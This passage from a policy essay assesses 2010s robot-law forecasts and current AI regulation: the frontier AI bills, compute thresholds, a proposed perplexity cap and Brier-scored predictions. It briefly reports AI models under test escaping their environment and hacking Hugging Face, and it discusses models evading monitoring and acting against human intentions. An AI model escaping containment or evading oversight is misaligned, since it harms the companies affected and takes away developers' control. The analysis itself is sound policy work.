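Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, praised Calo's account of the problems but rejected the idea that a technology has essential qualities. He argued that what matters about a technology depends on how people use it, which keeps changing. In 1991 a lawyer might have said that the essence of the internet was anonymous messages that crossed borders freely. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than they had thought.

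Balkin made the same point about injuries, arguing that robots' ability to hurt people seemed new to lawyers because judges and Congress had earlier chosen to limit liability for other harms caused by software. If courts had made software companies pay for lost data all along, a robot that dropped an iron on somebody's foot would have looked like another faulty program. On this view, a change in how the law treats software could make the distinction between robots and computers matter less, even if robots stayed the same. The recent suits against chatbot companies fit this view well.

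For this reason he did not separate robots sharply from AI programs, and he expected the boundary between them to blur. He thought people would use both in place of humans or animals, but only in some respects, which he called the **substitution effect**. He compared this to margarine, which people use to get the pleasure of butter without all the fat. An army might likewise send robots instead of soldiers because robots have no families and do not come home in body bags.

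Balkin predicted that people might treat the same robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. A nursing-home resident might talk to a robotic cat as a pet, while the home lists it as equipment and claims on its property insurance if it is damaged. He also expected people to take credit for the good their machines did, but to stress the machines' independence when they did harm.

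Balkin's general argument is almost impossible to refute, which is a weakness, because if any feature of a technology can become important through use, no outcome would count against him. It also gives legislators little guidance. Calo took a greater risk of being proved wrong by naming the qualities that would matter and the institution that should deal with them.

### Cars, drones and the missing commission

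As of December 2026, the United States had no federal robotics commission, and the European Parliament's similar request had not led to a robotics agency. American robot makers revived part of the idea in March 2025 by asking Congress for a national strategy and a federal robotics office. They mainly wanted help competing with China, which was also one of Calo's reasons for proposing a commission.

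Existing agencies kept regulating the robots in their own areas. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance since 2021, and it later penalised Cruise for an incomplete report. But it still had few specialists in automated cars, and the government dismissed several of them in February 2025. This lack of expertise supports Calo's diagnosis more than anything in the Toyota case does.

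The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates drones, did better than Calo expected. He complained in 2014 that the agency did not know what to say to Amazon about drone deliveries, "and so it says 'no'". The FAA certified Amazon's delivery operation in 2020, and the first customers got their parcels in late 2022. It also required most drones to broadcast an identification signal, much like the drone licence plates Calo had mentioned as a possibility. The process was slow, but it isn't clear that a commission that could only advise would have sped it up, since the FAA would still have had to decide whether the drones were safe.

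The Federal Communications Commission made the most drastic American rule about robots in 2026 when it banned imports of new foreign humanoids. The FCC succeeded the Federal Radio Commission, which Calo used as his model of an agency built around one technology.

### Laws for models

In 2023, legislators began creating new institutions for AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and software agents, rather than for robots. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU had to rework the text to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The EU's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whether or not it controls a robot. Robots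 come under other rules, such as the EU's 2023 regulation on machinery, which sets requirements for safety functions that rely on machine learning.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a state agency called the Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" models are the most capable ones), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It creates no such board, but it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

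New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

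In 2023, the federal government set up a small institute in the Commerce Department to test AI models and advise on their safety. The institute, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025, is the closest the government has come to creating Calo's commission. It began as a group of specialists who could not make rules, as Calo's proposed commission would have.

### Three bills in Congress

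Serious attempts to write a national law for frontier models began in the summer of 2026. A draft called the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Then on 23 July, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill meant to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

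The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how little such laws have to do with ordinary robots. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The first dangerous act it lists is helping to develop or release weapons such as chemical and biological ones. If a faulty update made 40 household robots knock their owners down the stairs over a week, too few people would be hurt to meet the definition. The falls would also probably not count as one incident, and the software might not be a frontier model.

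*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the summer.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
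| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet federal standards, and government can block them |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval regime | Yes |

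According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

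Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and Maloy is its only formal Republican supporter. All three also have little time left, because bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, though in a Congress that Democrats control.

If something like the SAFE AI Act passes, a small advisory body will have grown into a powerful regulator within about five years, and both Calo and his critics at Reason will have been right about how such agencies develop. However, that regulator will oversee AI models, and robots will still not have one.

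### Why lawyers pictured bodies

Many scholars who wrote about robots in the 2010s pictured a single machine with its own body, distinct from the people around it. This was reasonable at the time, because Google bought eight robotics companies in 2013, the American military was funding robot competitions, and states were licensing driverless cars. Lawyers who study injuries also naturally choose machines that can injure someone.

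Science fiction probably contributed to the idea that robots would need their own law. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that gave English the word "robot", factory-made workers rise up and exterminate humanity. Isaac Asimov responded with robots that must obey three built-in laws. These stories differ in mood, but both draw a clear line between robots and humans, and their suspense is about what will happen to the humans. Legal articles about robots often open with the same worry and then discuss what rules would keep the machines under human control.

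This explanation has limits. Calo said he was not writing about HAL or C-3PO, and he expected robots to improve only gradually. Asimov's readers also knew about minds without a single body, since some of his later machines merge into a network that manages the world economy. Balkin warned, more modestly, that people have so many vivid stories about artificial beings that they may mistake the stories for knowledge of what is coming.

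Even with real robots, a lawyer who pictures a separate body and asks what "the robot" did may overlook the people who were helping to run it. Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's junctions during the power cut partly because there were too few remote staff. A NEO that folds laundry may be operated over the internet by a 1X employee in a headset.

Robots and models also differ in when the law needs to act. If one robot hurts one person, a court can sort out the consequences afterwards. But if a company releases a model to hundreds of millions of users on the same day, and that model might help someone make a weapon, later compensation is a poor substitute for a check before release. This is probably the main reason legislators built new institutions for models and left robots to courts and existing agencies.

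Scholars of robot law moved towards software. The second volume of *Robot Law* (Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen, 2025) has 11 chapters, and judging by their titles, at least four are mainly about software: platform algorithms, medical AI, AI authorship, and AI and free speech. The move began before ChatGPT, because Ian Kerr, who co-wrote two of those four, died in 2019. The opening chapter rejects the debate over robot rights in favour of discussing human welfare.

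### Scoring Calo and Balkin

In a 2014 post on the website of the think tank IEET, the philosopher John Danaher broke Calo's argument into six legal changes that robots might require, which makes the forecast easier to assess.

| Expected change | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal category between person and object | None known |
| More strict liability | EU product liability now covers software; no general change in the United States |
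| A crime of deploying a machine that then causes a specific harm | None known |
| Less reliance on foreseeability | Little sign of it in American courts |
| More risk management | Common in the new AI laws |
| A dedicated regulator | None for robots; several offices for AI |

(In the published article, Calo discusses strict liability mainly in criminal law, while Danaher's list extends it to compensation.)

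The proposed crime was a response to machines doing illegal things that nobody intended. Calo's example was a program that buys random things online and might one day buy something illegal. Within months, a program in a Swiss art project bought ecstasy pills on the dark web, and the police seized them in January 2015. Prosecutors did not charge the artists, because they accepted the work's artistic purpose as legitimate, so the question of intent went unanswered.

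The forecast that robotics would prove exceptional partly held, though a strict scorer could call it failed. Governments changed their institutions to deal with machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and Calo often wrote of "robotics and artificial intelligence" together. But robots were supposed to be a harder case than the internet because they have bodies, and the systematic changes came for programs without bodies. Robots in common use, from vacuum cleaners to drones, have needed specific rules but no systematic change to the law. The part of the forecast about scholarship held best, since robot law became a recognised field with its own conference and books, even if much of it is now about AI.

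The recommendation to create a commission was not adopted. The accompanying forecast of piecemeal policy was correct, but outcomes did not clearly get worse. The forecast about foreign competitors partly held. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but its huge manufacturing sector explains this better than its robot law does, and American companies still led in AI models.

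Balkin predicted that robots would be treated sometimes as objects and sometimes as persons. That forecast is rated "held" for how people behave, though he deserves limited credit because soldiers were already mourning bomb-disposal robots when he wrote. It is rated only "partly held" for the law, because courts have nearly always treated machines as objects. However, Delaware's draft bill would presume that an AI agent intends its acts, much like a legal fiction Balkin had suggested. He also correctly expected the line between robots and AI to blur, at least for legislators, who now write definitions that apply whether or not a system has a body.

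He was most accurate about opportunism. Air Canada apparently tried to blame its chatbot, and in *Garcia*, Character.AI claimed free-speech protection for its chatbot's words while denying that it owed any duty of care to the boy who read them.

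## Whether the record applies to far more capable AI

Calo and Balkin wrote about machines that took years to build and more years to reach customers. Legislators are now writing rules for AI models that improve within months, and some developers expect models to outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Old predictions about cars, care robots and vacuum cleaners may not help us anticipate the law for such systems.

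### What carries over

Legal predictions depend partly on how courts and legislatures act, and the same institutions would deal with far more capable AI. They can take years to act. The Benavides case was still on appeal more than seven years after the crash, and the new product liability rules start nearly ten years after the European Parliament's 2017 request.

Cases about AI models have not moved much faster so far. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not sue OpenAI over its safeguards until November, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The case could take years to reach a judgment.

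Today's forecasters also resemble those of the 2010s. Professors still write hoping to get a law passed, and executives still have products to sell. Companies change their positions when their interests change. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Where the comparison breaks down

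Predictions of when robots would arrive were usually too early, but recent predictions of AI progress have often been too late. Adding ten years to every promised date would have been a sound rule for household robots but a bad one for AI. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, gave at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a "remarkable acceleration" since then in OpenAI's published measurements of its models.

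Many conditional forecasts about robots were never tested because capable robots did not arrive. LoPucki's criminal company with no humans in it would require only software that can run a business unaided, which could exist long before a robot that can lift a patient out of bed. Such forecasts may be more relevant to the 2030s than to the 2010s.

Software also spreads faster than vehicles. Suppose a flaw causes one serious injury per million hours of use. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 15 hours a day, would take about 22 days to cause the first injury. A chatbot with 100 million users who each use it for half an hour a day would cause about 50 injuries on the first day. The chatbot company would probably learn of the flaw sooner and could correct it within hours, but nobody can correct copies that users have already downloaded to their computers.

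Finally, courts and regulators learn from small cases. When a Waymo slightly injured a child in Santa Monica, federal investigators could study the accident before anything worse happened. If the first serious case involving a very capable model is an engineered pandemic, courts will have had no smaller cases to learn from, and no defendant could pay for the damage. The Hugging Face hack suggests that warnings may come first, but it is only one example.

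The record is a better guide to how quickly institutions respond than to what they will face. A five-year delay in responding did limited harm when the technology arrived ten years later than predicted, but the same delay could do more harm if far more capable AI arrives on time.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an official British inquiry in the early 1900s that considered dust from unpaved roads the most serious problem with cars. When people began to worry about exhaust fumes and congestion, whole cities already depended on cars.

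Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars shows a risk of legislating early, because its definition was too broad. California passed its law on companion chatbots only after teenagers had died.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes much the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. AI makes the dilemma harder because the time between "too early" and "too late" may be very short.

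Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to search for signs that they had been wrong. On this view, a law's accuracy matters less than how quickly legislators can find and fix its mistakes.

### General rules and compute thresholds

A technology-neutral rule, such as the duty to take reasonable care, isn't tied to a particular machine, so it doesn't go out of date when the machines change. The evidence for such rules is fairly good. A Florida jury applied ordinary product law to Autopilot, and the EU's 1985 rules on defective products lasted four decades. By contrast, EU legislators had to rework the AI Act before they passed it.

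But general wording can leave it unclear how the law applies. Lawyers argued for years about whether software was a "product", and a company deciding how thoroughly to test a model today cannot know what a court will consider reasonable in 2032. These rules also apply mostly after someone has been harmed.

Legislators who want to act earlier need a measurable fact to trigger a rule. So far they have mostly used compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53's is 10²⁶.

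On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports his view that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the hack happened.

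The threshold failed because the relationship between compute and capability changed. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points to training in reasoning, which turns compute into capability at a different rate from earlier kinds of training. The disclosure is also a problem for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, as backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If a dangerous model needs less compute than expected, somebody could train it on an unmonitored cluster.

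Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations for large developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers. McCandlish's figures weaken his comparison with leading models, and limiting the rule to large developers would spare many small ones. But a lower threshold may only postpone the problem, because if algorithms keep improving, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ calculations will eventually match the best models of 2026.

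### The proposal to cap perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a trigger closer to capability itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed perplexity as the measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

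Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave the two words of a test probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, known as pretraining loss.

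In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems and behaving as they want. Anthropic's chief science officer focused on this difference in a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

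The most serious problem is that loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal capability index, as given in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss compared with GPT-4o | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
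| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so the geometric mean is zero and the perplexity is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into units, or trained its model to predict several words at once, because the company might have good scientific reasons to do so.

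Third, a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov found that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, or between 16 and 34 months across the 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If a cap led those companies to put all their effort into the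 second stage, the slowdown would probably be smaller.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the cap. Capability could then jump when the cap ended, or if somebody broke it or stole the methods. They still support a cap as one measure among several, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay allows more time for safety work.

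The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who first proposed the idea, wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan also wants to track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the danger, but a company can test a finished model only after building it. Loss can be measured earlier, and Kaplan accepts that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It therefore makes sense to combine loss with the measures Kaplan wants.

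Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until somebody adds those details, the proposal is too vague for anyone to violate and remains a recommendation from a company that would be subject to the limits.

### Reports, expiry dates and lawsuits

Incident reporting requires less foresight, because legislators only have to decide what companies must disclose. It has worked fairly well for cars, as the penalties against Cruise show, and SB 53 applies it to AI. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers see the law largely as a way to produce evidence for later policies, with companies designing their own precautions and the state checking their claims.

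*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. The law's reporting duty depends on a compute threshold, so the threshold's weakness also weakens the duty. The federal rule for cars depends on whether there was a crash and whether an automated system was in use, regardless of how much computing went into the software. A reporting rule for AI would be more reliable if it also depended on what happened.

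An expiry date, like the one in Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies, forces legislators to reconsider a law, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. But legislatures often renew temporary laws by habit. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Expiry is also riskier for a cap on capability than for a company-law experiment, because of the unused progress that Larsen and colleagues describe.

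Waiting for cases lets the law develop from real facts, and this has worked tolerably well for self-driving cars. It also has two drawbacks that would grow with more capable AI. Companies settle the most informative cases, as Uber and Character.AI did, so courts never rule on them. And by the time a court decides what safeguards OpenAI should have had in July 2026, the models in question will probably be obsolete.

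On this evidence, general liability rules and broad incident reporting are the safest choices, since both remain useful if the forecasts behind them are wrong. Checks before release are justified mainly for harms that courts could not remedy. These checks need a trigger that regulators can change quickly, because SB 53's threshold failed to cover an important case within months.

### Two claims in gradable form

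Forecasters could at least make their claims easier to check than the ones from the 2010s. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI speeds up its own development until it is better than any human expert. Because Erdil gave a number, the claim can have a **Brier score**, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

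Score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If there is no intelligence explosion before 2029, Erdil scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If there is one, he scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Christiano's 8% for the Olympiad scored (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If Erdil believes the chance is 20%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. Saying 5% to sound sober would raise it to about 0.18, and saying 50% to sound alarmed would raise it to 0.25. One score reveals little about a forecaster, however, since a 20% event should happen one time in five.

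Erdil's claim has a date and a probability but no agreed source that would settle whether an AI is better than every expert. Two other current claims need more work. The Carnegie report expects incidents such as unauthorised access to databases to become more frequent and consequential as AI improves. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of serious AI incidents from 2027, which suggests this version:

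- **Incidents:** The summary published in 2028 will count more critical safety incidents than the one published in 2027. Probability: 75%. If either summary gives no count, the prediction is void.

This leaves out "consequential", which would require a measure of damage, and it counts reports instead of incidents. If California widens the reporting duty in 2027, the number of reports could rise even if AI became safer.

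Altman and Brockman made a recommendation, so the gradable version has to be about whether companies adopt it:

- **Shared limit:** By 31 December 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will each have published a commitment to the same numerical limit on AI capability, with a named outside body to check it. Probability: 10%. The companies' own websites settle the question.

The probability is low because OpenAI and Anthropic have not settled on a measure and the deadline is close. It would be even lower if both had not published data that companies usually keep secret and said they want to cooperate.

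| Prediction | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion before 2029 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| More reported incidents | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Shared limit by the end of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Brier scores are least useful for the claims that worry people most. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1% and another at 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are almost the same, although a tenfold difference in risk could determine whether an expensive safety law is worth passing. Forecasters can make such claims easier to test by also predicting smaller events that should come first, such as further escapes from test environments.
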